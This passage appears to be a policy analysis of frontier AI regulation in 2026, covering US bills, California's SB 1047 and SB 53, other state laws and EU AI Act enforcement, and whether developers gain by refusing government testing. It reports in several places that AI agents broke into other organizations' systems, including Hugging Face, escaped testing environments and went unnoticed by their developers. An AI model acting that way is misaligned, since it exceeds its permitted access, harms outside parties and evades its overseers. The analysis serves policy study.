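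Lawmakers and outside groups have made many new proposals. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI systems malfunction. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

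The large number of bills could make the threat more or less credible. A developer might reasonably fear that one of them will pass, but they also compete for the same hearings, staff and floor time. Gottheimer listed chips, child protection and jobs alongside rogue AI agents as subjects for the next Congress, and said members would not be able to "boil the ocean on day one". He thought they could begin with national security and critical infrastructure.

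Voters gave legislators a reason to act on AI, but the polls do not show that voters want legislation on model testing. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters gave AI and data centers major or crucial weight when choosing a candidate for Congress. The question combined the two issues, and voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. Someone worried about electricity prices could have given the combined issue major weight without having an opinion on model testing.

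Hendrix reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. The Republican figure matters most for a bill that needs Republican senators' votes. But a slim majority who want more regulation in general may not punish a senator for voting against one bill, especially if he can say he preferred another.

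Trahan's and Obernolte's forecasts were too optimistic even when they had agreed on a text. A House vote on some AI safety bill looks likely in 2027, but Congress looks much less likely to enact compulsory government testing, because that would need votes from a party whose president has explicitly chosen voluntary testing.

### Whether refusing a test would help a bill pass

None of this yet makes the threat conditional on whether developers cooperate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act would cover developers based on computing power, revenue and spending. Neither would exempt a developer that had volunteered for testing for years, or lapse if the whole industry cooperated. By contrast, the delayed statute that Halfteck proposed would take effect only if firms failed to deliver.

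Legislators could still drop a bill if voluntary testing satisfied them, so their reasons for writing it matter too. Blumenthal complained in 2025 that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company might hope to answer that complaint by testing more. But Hawley also wanted Congress and the public to be better informed about AI's risks, and confidential tests at CAISI do little to inform the public.

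The bills of 2026 responded more to accidents than to developers refusing testers. Subramanyam's containment language and the kill switch bill covered in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) were both responses to the Hugging Face breach. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed for a week what its agents were doing, and argued that companies' own reports and evaluations were not enough. Gottheimer spoke of "warning signs flashing red" when he announced his bill in September, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In these statements, the legislators objected to what AI systems had done and to the voluntary system itself, but did not accuse any developer of turning testers away.

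OpenAI had also been cooperating with CAISI for about two years when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its cooperation did not protect it from new bills. The cooperation may still have helped, for example by persuading some members to prefer audits to a ban, but the timing of the bills is no evidence of this.

Cooperation could still lower the chance of a law indirectly. If legislators react to accidents, a test that finds a flaw in time to prevent one removes a reason to legislate. A developer hoping to avoid a law this way would want thorough testing, while one that only wanted credit for cooperating might be content with a short, superficial test. But a rival's accident could lead to the same law, which weakens the incentive to be thorough.

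The effect of a refusal also depends on which stage of lawmaking it influences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing bill has an 80 percent chance of passing the House, then a 40 percent chance of passing the Senate, and then a 30 percent chance of being signed by the president or enacted over his veto. The chance of a law is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 9.6 percent. If a developer's refusal angers House Democrats and raises the chance of House passage to 95 percent, the overall chance rises only to 11.4 percent. For a law that would cost the developer $400 million, this adds $7.2 million to its expected loss, far less than the $30 million cost of testing in the earlier examples. If the refusal instead doubles the chance at the presidential stage to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to 19.2 percent and the expected loss rises by $38.4 million, which is enough to make the developer cooperate.

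Anger among people who already want a law adds little to the threat. Refusing CAISI testing is riskier for a developer if it would change the minds of the president and the Republican senators who have so far been content with voluntary testing. Some Republicans might react strongly if a company kept a dangerous model from national security officials, since Hawley and Lawler have already backed compulsory testing. Others might see refusal as a company's right under a voluntary program. No major developer has publicly refused CAISI outright, so the political reaction is untested.

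## California's veto of SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, then signed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois also passed laws. A developer estimating the odds of regulation could learn from these events how far a legislature would go and how much organized opposition could remove from a bill.

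### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with some costly modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

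SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess the model before release and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

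Under SB 1047, developers would have tested their own models, and the government would have tested none. A developer's first signed statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after release, so officials might have learned of a dangerous model only once the public had it. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom that this power covered the entire bill and applied before any harm had occurred. SB 1047 was almost the reverse of access-only testing, because a judge could have stopped a model's release even though officials would not have examined it.

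For a violation that caused injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. An injunction against a flagship model might have cost its developer more than either fine.

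Under SB 1047, as under the later bills in Congress, a developer that cooperated with federal testers would still have had all of these duties. Developers would only have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), alongside other standards.

SB 1047 was also strict by international standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites experts who believe that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

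### How the bill shrank on its way to the governor

State senator Scott Wiener gave up several of the bill's stricter parts before it reached Newsom. The March version analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) would have set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In a May letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), a coalition of business groups objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training.

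Wiener made further concessions in August. He removed the penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard developers had to meet and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The final text required "reasonable care". Another amendment limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety, according to Pluribus News. The bill kept some state oversight through a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve changes to the computing thresholds.

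Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became weaker. Senators first passed it 32–1 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, but their final vote on August 29 was 30–9. Lobbying may have changed some minds, or some senators may have voted yes in May just to keep the bill moving. The Assembly's vote on August 28 was 48–16 according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but 49–15 according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

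By either vote count, the bill's supporters could not have overridden a veto without winning more votes. An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members. Developers that wanted to stop the bill therefore needed to persuade only the governor.

### Two letters written on the same day

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, lobbied against the bill, as did OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta, according to Michigan Public (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters, The Markup (2024) reported. Meta complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", in a letter quoted by Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Other opponents included the startup incubator Y Combinator and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. They worried that compliance costs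 would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source tools, according to CalMatters (2024).

Supporters of the bill included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers. Musk also ran xAI, so his support meant that AI developers were divided.

OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their positions on SB 1047 on August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks involved national security and federal agencies had the expertise. It cited its voluntary commitments to the White House and its support for a bill in Congress that would give the US AI Safety Institute legislative backing. OpenAI used this cooperation with the federal government as an argument against a state law. That is consistent with developers cooperating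 federally to avoid fifty sets of state rules, but a company would cite such a record whatever its original motive, so the letter doesn't show why OpenAI had cooperated.

The bill's supporters used the same record to argue for it. They said SB 1047 would have made developers follow requirements similar to the White House commitments, KQED reported. A developer that volunteers for tests risks setting a similar precedent for legislation.

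Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and it judged the new text to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic had made a possible law less burdensome by negotiating over the wording. It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred and to vague language about audits.

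The letter is also rare written evidence of what a developer expected from legislators. Anthropic wrote that California would be dealing with AI regulation for years whether or not this bill passed, and that it feared Congress would not act in time. Although Anthropic had a reason to flatter the governor about his state's importance, a company hoping for no regulation would have had little reason to tell him that a veto would not end the matter.

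### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) gave two main objections in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used for critical decisions or in risky settings.

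Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but rejected the case for leaving AI unregulated. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument, which was that those effects should be left to the federal government.

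Some observers doubted that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that a bill covering more models would have been more likely to be vetoed. He suspected that Newsom was worried about the effect on industry, had yielded to lobbying or had presidential ambitions in mind. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers considered lobbying by technology and venture capital firms a key factor, along with opposition from California's members of Congress. Eight of those members had written to Newsom on August 15, and the House Science Committee Democrats published another letter of objection after the bill was amended.

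SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, supports the doubters. According to CSIS, it applies only to models above 10^26 operations whose developers have at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so it has the narrow focus on big models and big companies that Newsom had criticized. But Wiener had removed the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases, which made the burden on developers much lighter. This suggests Newsom cared more about the burden than about which models the law covered, although he could also have thought that a modest disclosure law needed less precise targeting than a ban.

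### What developers could learn from the veto

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the veto signaled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos, and probably nobody's going to make them fix it". On this reading, a developer facing a strict bill should hire lobbyists, recruit friendly members of Congress and wait for the governor to veto it, because offering tests or other concessions would be wasted effort.

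The other reading is that the veto only delayed a law and made it milder. Newsom committed in his veto message to further work on legislation, and on the same day he announced that experts would help the state develop its approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Even CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which thanked Newsom for the veto, said in the same statement that policymakers would work on new standards in 2025.

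In May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held a hearing on frontier models. Its background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), said that federal efforts to regulate AI were being dismantled and that California could remain a leader. In June Newsom's experts published their report, which emphasized transparency, evaluations by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. In September, one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener.

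The sequence rules out the strongest version of Marcus's lesson, since states did eventually impose requirements on developers. It is still consistent with a weaker version, because opponents gained a year and escaped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that lobbying could not prevent a law but could cut its cost to a developer from $400 million to $40 million. Spending $20 million on lobbying would then be worthwhile, even if the company was certain that some law would pass.

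The two readings also predict different behavior. A company that believed it could defeat any bill would oppose every new one outright, while a company that expected a law to pass would try to influence its text. Anthropic tried to influence the text in 2025 by publishing a transparency framework that legislators could adopt at state, federal or international level. CSIS counts Anthropic's framework among the lightest of the nine it compared, and notes with surprise that it left out security measures. Companies also fought parts of the new bills, with considerable success. They could reasonably have concluded from 2024 that opposing a bill and influencing its text both worked.

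### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to write a safety framework, publish it (with sensitive parts removed if necessary), assess their models for catastrophic risks and take steps to reduce those risks. The laws define a catastrophe narrowly, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

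The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will generally have 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have barred them from deploying high-risk models and required outside evaluation. The final version dropped both requirements, along with whistleblower protections, and adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

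Illinois went further with SB 315, approved in 2026, which requires evaluation by an outside party. CSIS notes that the evaluators also have legal duties. California legislators have also considered private assessment and auditing of AI in two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| | Outside audit or evaluation | Government test before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Yearly audit from 2026 | No | Yes, through a court |
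| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | No | No |
| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Optional, with the same disclosure | No | No; legislators removed a ban on deploying high-risk models |
| SB 315 (approved 2026) | Compulsory | No | No |

None of these states requires developers to give a model to government testers. One probable reason is that states have no equivalent of CAISI. OpenAI warned in 2024 that states would compete with federal agencies for a small number of experts, and Anthropic suggested that California rely on federal guidance when writing its own rules. To test models itself, a state would need specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, and access to secrets that the federal government may not share.

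The laws did not require Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model in April 2026. The company judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for a public launch and offered it only to selected organizations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model publicly.

### Whether strict bills always fail

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that stay close to what companies already do have become law. It also describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York followed the final version of SB 53 and a Massachusetts bill copied it. A developer that accepted this account would consider a state law almost certain but see almost no chance of one with blocking authority.

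The pattern is real, but it depends on very few cases. SB 1047 is the only strict bill among them that reached a governor and was vetoed. The sponsors of New York's bill weakened it until it could pass. Illinois fits the pattern poorly, because it enacted the compulsory outside evaluation that companies had successfully opposed in California and New York. Virginia and Connecticut have since adopted a system of independent verification organizations. Legislators may therefore be moving towards stricter rules in small steps, which are easy to miss when comparing bills at a single moment.

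What companies already do also changes over time. Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, after negotiating with governments and while SB 1047 was before California's legislature. If some of them wrote safety frameworks partly because they expected regulation, a later law requiring such frameworks is partly a result of the earlier threat. CSIS describes the process as "coevolution" between governments and companies, and the dates alone do not establish which side acted first.

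A law that copies voluntary practice still constrains developers. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans or test results. Once a plan is a legal duty, a company can no longer quietly abandon it when a rival moves faster.

If legislators mostly turn existing practice into law, the access that developers already give federal testers is an obvious candidate for the next round of bills. States do not yet require this access, but a company worried about setting a precedent might still prefer to keep it informal and vary it from model to model, so that legislators would find it harder to copy into law.

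### The attempts to stop the states

In 2025 opponents of state AI regulation tried three times to restrict it. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. New York's Senate approved the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium. Supporters of a federal measure to override state AI laws later tried to add one to the annual defense bill and failed.

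President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration had already recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether those rules interfered with its work. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override existing and future state AI laws.

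The order was itself a conditional threat to state legislators, since a state that passed an onerous law might lose money. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act the same month, or Illinois from passing SB 315 the next year. It may have influenced how strict the laws were, since New York's final text moved closer to California's, but industry opposition and the example of SB 53 could also explain that change. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and a private letter like the one the White House sent to Utah's senate leader may work faster.

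The repeated attempts are good evidence that the administration expected state laws to matter. A president has little reason to create a litigation task force against bills he thinks will never pass. The evidence about developers is less direct. Donors to the super PAC Leading the Future have funded a campaign for one national standard, and OpenAI was already objecting to a patchwork of state laws in 2024. But the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures cover many subjects, including deepfakes and hiring, and a company could want relief from all of them without particularly fearing a law on frontier models.

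The failure of the preemption attempts probably mattered more to developers than the attempts themselves. After the 99–1 vote, developers could no longer count on Congress to preempt state laws without imposing federal duties. This made the threat of state laws more credible and gave companies a stronger reason to accept some federal regulation in exchange for preemption.

State legislation gave developers much less reason to accept tests at CAISI. A developer can comply with all three state laws without ever giving a model to CAISI or any other federal tester. A public refusal might persuade legislators in California or New York to require testing in their next bill, but they would first have to find a qualified tester.

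## The EU AI Act as a threat carried out

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed European officials to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. No American state has given its officials either power. The Act is therefore the clearest case of legislators carrying out a threat to regulate frontier developers, although they never offered to drop the law if the companies behaved well.

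### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch. The member states' governments settled their position on December 6, 2022, days after the launch, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. CSIS says the EU then scrambled to make the Act address generative models. The resulting rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023.

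CSIS reports that government representatives were reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers. Even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered a compulsory shutdown mechanism or duties for companies that rent out computing power, both of which California's legislature approved in SB 1047. Meanwhile, OpenAI was publicly asking governments to license powerful models. The Act doesn't require such a license, so on this point it is less strict than OpenAI's proposal, although a company can call for a strict law that it doesn't expect to get.

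Legislators were reacting to a new kind of product, not to developers turning testers away. Leading companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, during the Act's negotiations, and European legislators regulated them anyway. Cooperation with governments seems to have done little to make a European law less likely, though it may have helped keep the duties light.

### What developers have to test

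The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Every developer of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, an organized attempt to find the model's weaknesses and ways to misuse it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

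These extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission's AI Office can also add smaller models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about 18 models had passed the European threshold by May 2026, and three had passed the American one.

CSIS reads the Act as letting developers carry out the evaluations themselves, and as treating outside evaluation as a valuable option. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer that wanted to keep outsiders away from its models could contest her stricter interpretation, perhaps in court.

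### From a question to a fine

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can increase the pressure on a developer in stages. It can start by requesting documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 91 of the Act, the developer "shall supply" the information requested.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this, and an alert from its scientific panel can prompt an evaluation, according to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Under the rules reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, the Commission can request access to the model through an API (a software connection) or other technical means, including source code.

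Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, likens this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

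These powers come much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than anything CAISI or UK AISI has. A single institution can request information, inspect the model and impose a penalty without waiting for a legislature to act.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Articles 91 to 93 don't require developers to submit each new model or wait for permission to launch it. Officials have to find grounds to intervene. The Act therefore combines compulsory access with a blocking authority that the Commission would probably use mostly after a launch. Gottheimer's bill in Congress would instead make developers wait for permission.

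A developer that ignores any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3 percent limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
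|---|---|---|
| €100m | €3m | €15m |
| €500m | €15m | €15m |
| €20bn | €600m | €600m |

Article 101 also sets the 3 percent ceiling for developers that intentionally or negligently withhold information or deny access. Christoph instead gives a lower ceiling for those offenses, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million.

Suppose the firm with €20 billion in turnover would lose €30 million by obeying a request. If it cared only about the fine, it would refuse only if refusing raised its chance of paying the full €600 million by less than five percentage points. Losing the European market might cost the firm more. If it earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, or about €417 million a month, six weeks without European sales would cost it nearly as much in revenue as the largest fine.

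### Signing the Code or staying outside it

Developers can choose how to show that they comply with the Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers who don't sign. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Christoph adds Amazon and calls Meta the most prominent developer outside the Code.

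The safety chapter goes further than the Act by requiring outside evaluation. A signatory can avoid it only if its model resembles one already considered safe or it can't find suitable experts. According to CSIS, companies complained that this exceeded the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the risk mitigation group, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived in a somewhat weaker form, and most leading developers signed.

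They had a reason to sign even if they disliked that requirement. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, and tells other developers to expect more requests for information and to answer in more detail. This conditional threat is more credible than a threat of legislation because the Commission can carry it out without a new law. But more paperwork is a mild penalty for a company of Meta's size.

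It is hard to tell whether the Commission has carried out this threat, because it has not named the companies that received its first requests. Virkkunen said that some developers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set of requests about copyright and training data. These went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Talking to officials evidently spared some companies a formal request, whether or not they had signed the Code.

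OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but they still received the most pointed questions after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Meta's models had also been involved in hacking incidents, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, but the Commission has not publicly singled out Meta in the same way. It may have questioned Meta privately, or Meta's incidents may have been less serious. Still, Meta has not yet faced any publicly known consequence for not signing.

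### A year of duties without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had duties under the Act that the Commission could not yet enforce. They knew the date its enforcement powers would begin, so the period is a rare chance to see how companies behave in the months before a regulator can compel them.

In April 2026 the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in Europe. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had committed to the Code and so had to assess and reduce risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Regnier later warned that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The IAPP article adds that Anthropic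 had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* welcomed the offer but noted that it showed how much European regulators still depended on companies volunteering.

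Fear of the August deadline can't by itself explain this difference, because both companies had signed the Code and faced the same deadline. OpenAI may have wanted European customers, or to look more helpful than a rival that was under pressure. Anthropic had a security reason to limit how many people had access to Mythos. The certainty that the EU would later be able to compel access was evidently not enough to make every developer offer it early.

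### What the Commission has done with its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents before it could compel them to. Foo (2026) reported that senior officials confirmed this on July 31, two days before the Commission's powers took effect. The companies may have wanted to make a good impression on their new supervisor, but the incidents were already public by then, so staying silent would have hidden little.

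The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. They were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. But Article 91 requires companies to answer requests about general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows fines for not answering. The word "simple" therefore probably makes little legal difference. Virkkunen said every company had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

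In October Virkkunen discussed the requests publicly at a summit in Dublin. The Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

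Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had reported incidents but said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Developers can't report what they don't know, even when the law requires them to report, which is one argument for letting officials examine models directly.

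By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluations, requests to restrict a model or fines under these powers. Virkkunen told the Portuguese reporters that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Uuk reports that three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called in an open letter to EU leaders for the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

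Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never go further. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros under its digital rules in one week of July 2026. A developer that assumes a slow start means weak enforcement could face large fines later.

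### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents the Commission is asking about. The difficulty, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is that the agents escaped from testing environments. A developer could argue that a model it is still testing is not yet on the European market and is therefore outside the Commission's authority.

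According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Commission could claim authority over a powerful model that a developer uses only inside the company. It is less clear whether a safety test counts as putting a system into service. According to Arab48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

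The answer affects how the EU compares with CAISI and UK AISI, which do some of their most useful work before a model's release. If the developers' lawyers are right, Europe has made access compulsory only after release, when the public may already be exposed to much of the danger, and access to unreleased models still depends on developers' goodwill.

### Signs of retreat and of resolve

In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments approved the package on June 29 (Council of the European Union, 2026), five weeks before the duties would have started.

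The Omnibus is weak evidence that the EU is retreating from regulating frontier developers, although a developer could reasonably conclude that European legislators will soften a law when a deadline approaches. Frontier developers got no comparable delay, since the Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Act also gained a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on December 2, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover.

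A shortage of staff is a better reason to doubt the threat. Christoph writes that the unit supervising the most powerful models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the open letter, the Act's strictest duties also depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A developer might fear a €600 million fine much less if it doubted anyone could prove a violation.

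The leading developers are still trying to influence the rules. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards with government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They would have little reason to do this if they thought the Act was meaningless, although they could also be looking ahead to rules elsewhere. Developers may face more demands in Europe, since Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

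### What the Act tells developers about Congress

The Act shows that a large legislature can regulate frontier developers, but it is little evidence of whether Congress will, because a US bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who prefers voluntary testing. A developer that considered Congress paralyzed in 2023 had no strong reason to change its mind when the EU passed the Act.

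American laws resemble the European one, but CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order influenced the computing thresholds in both American and European laws, and many of the same experts, campaigners and companies took part in both debates. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European Code. The laws could therefore have become similar without pressure from Brussels.

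European leaders want more influence. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said after the midterm elections that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI rules, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. The US administration has been less receptive. It declined to support a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

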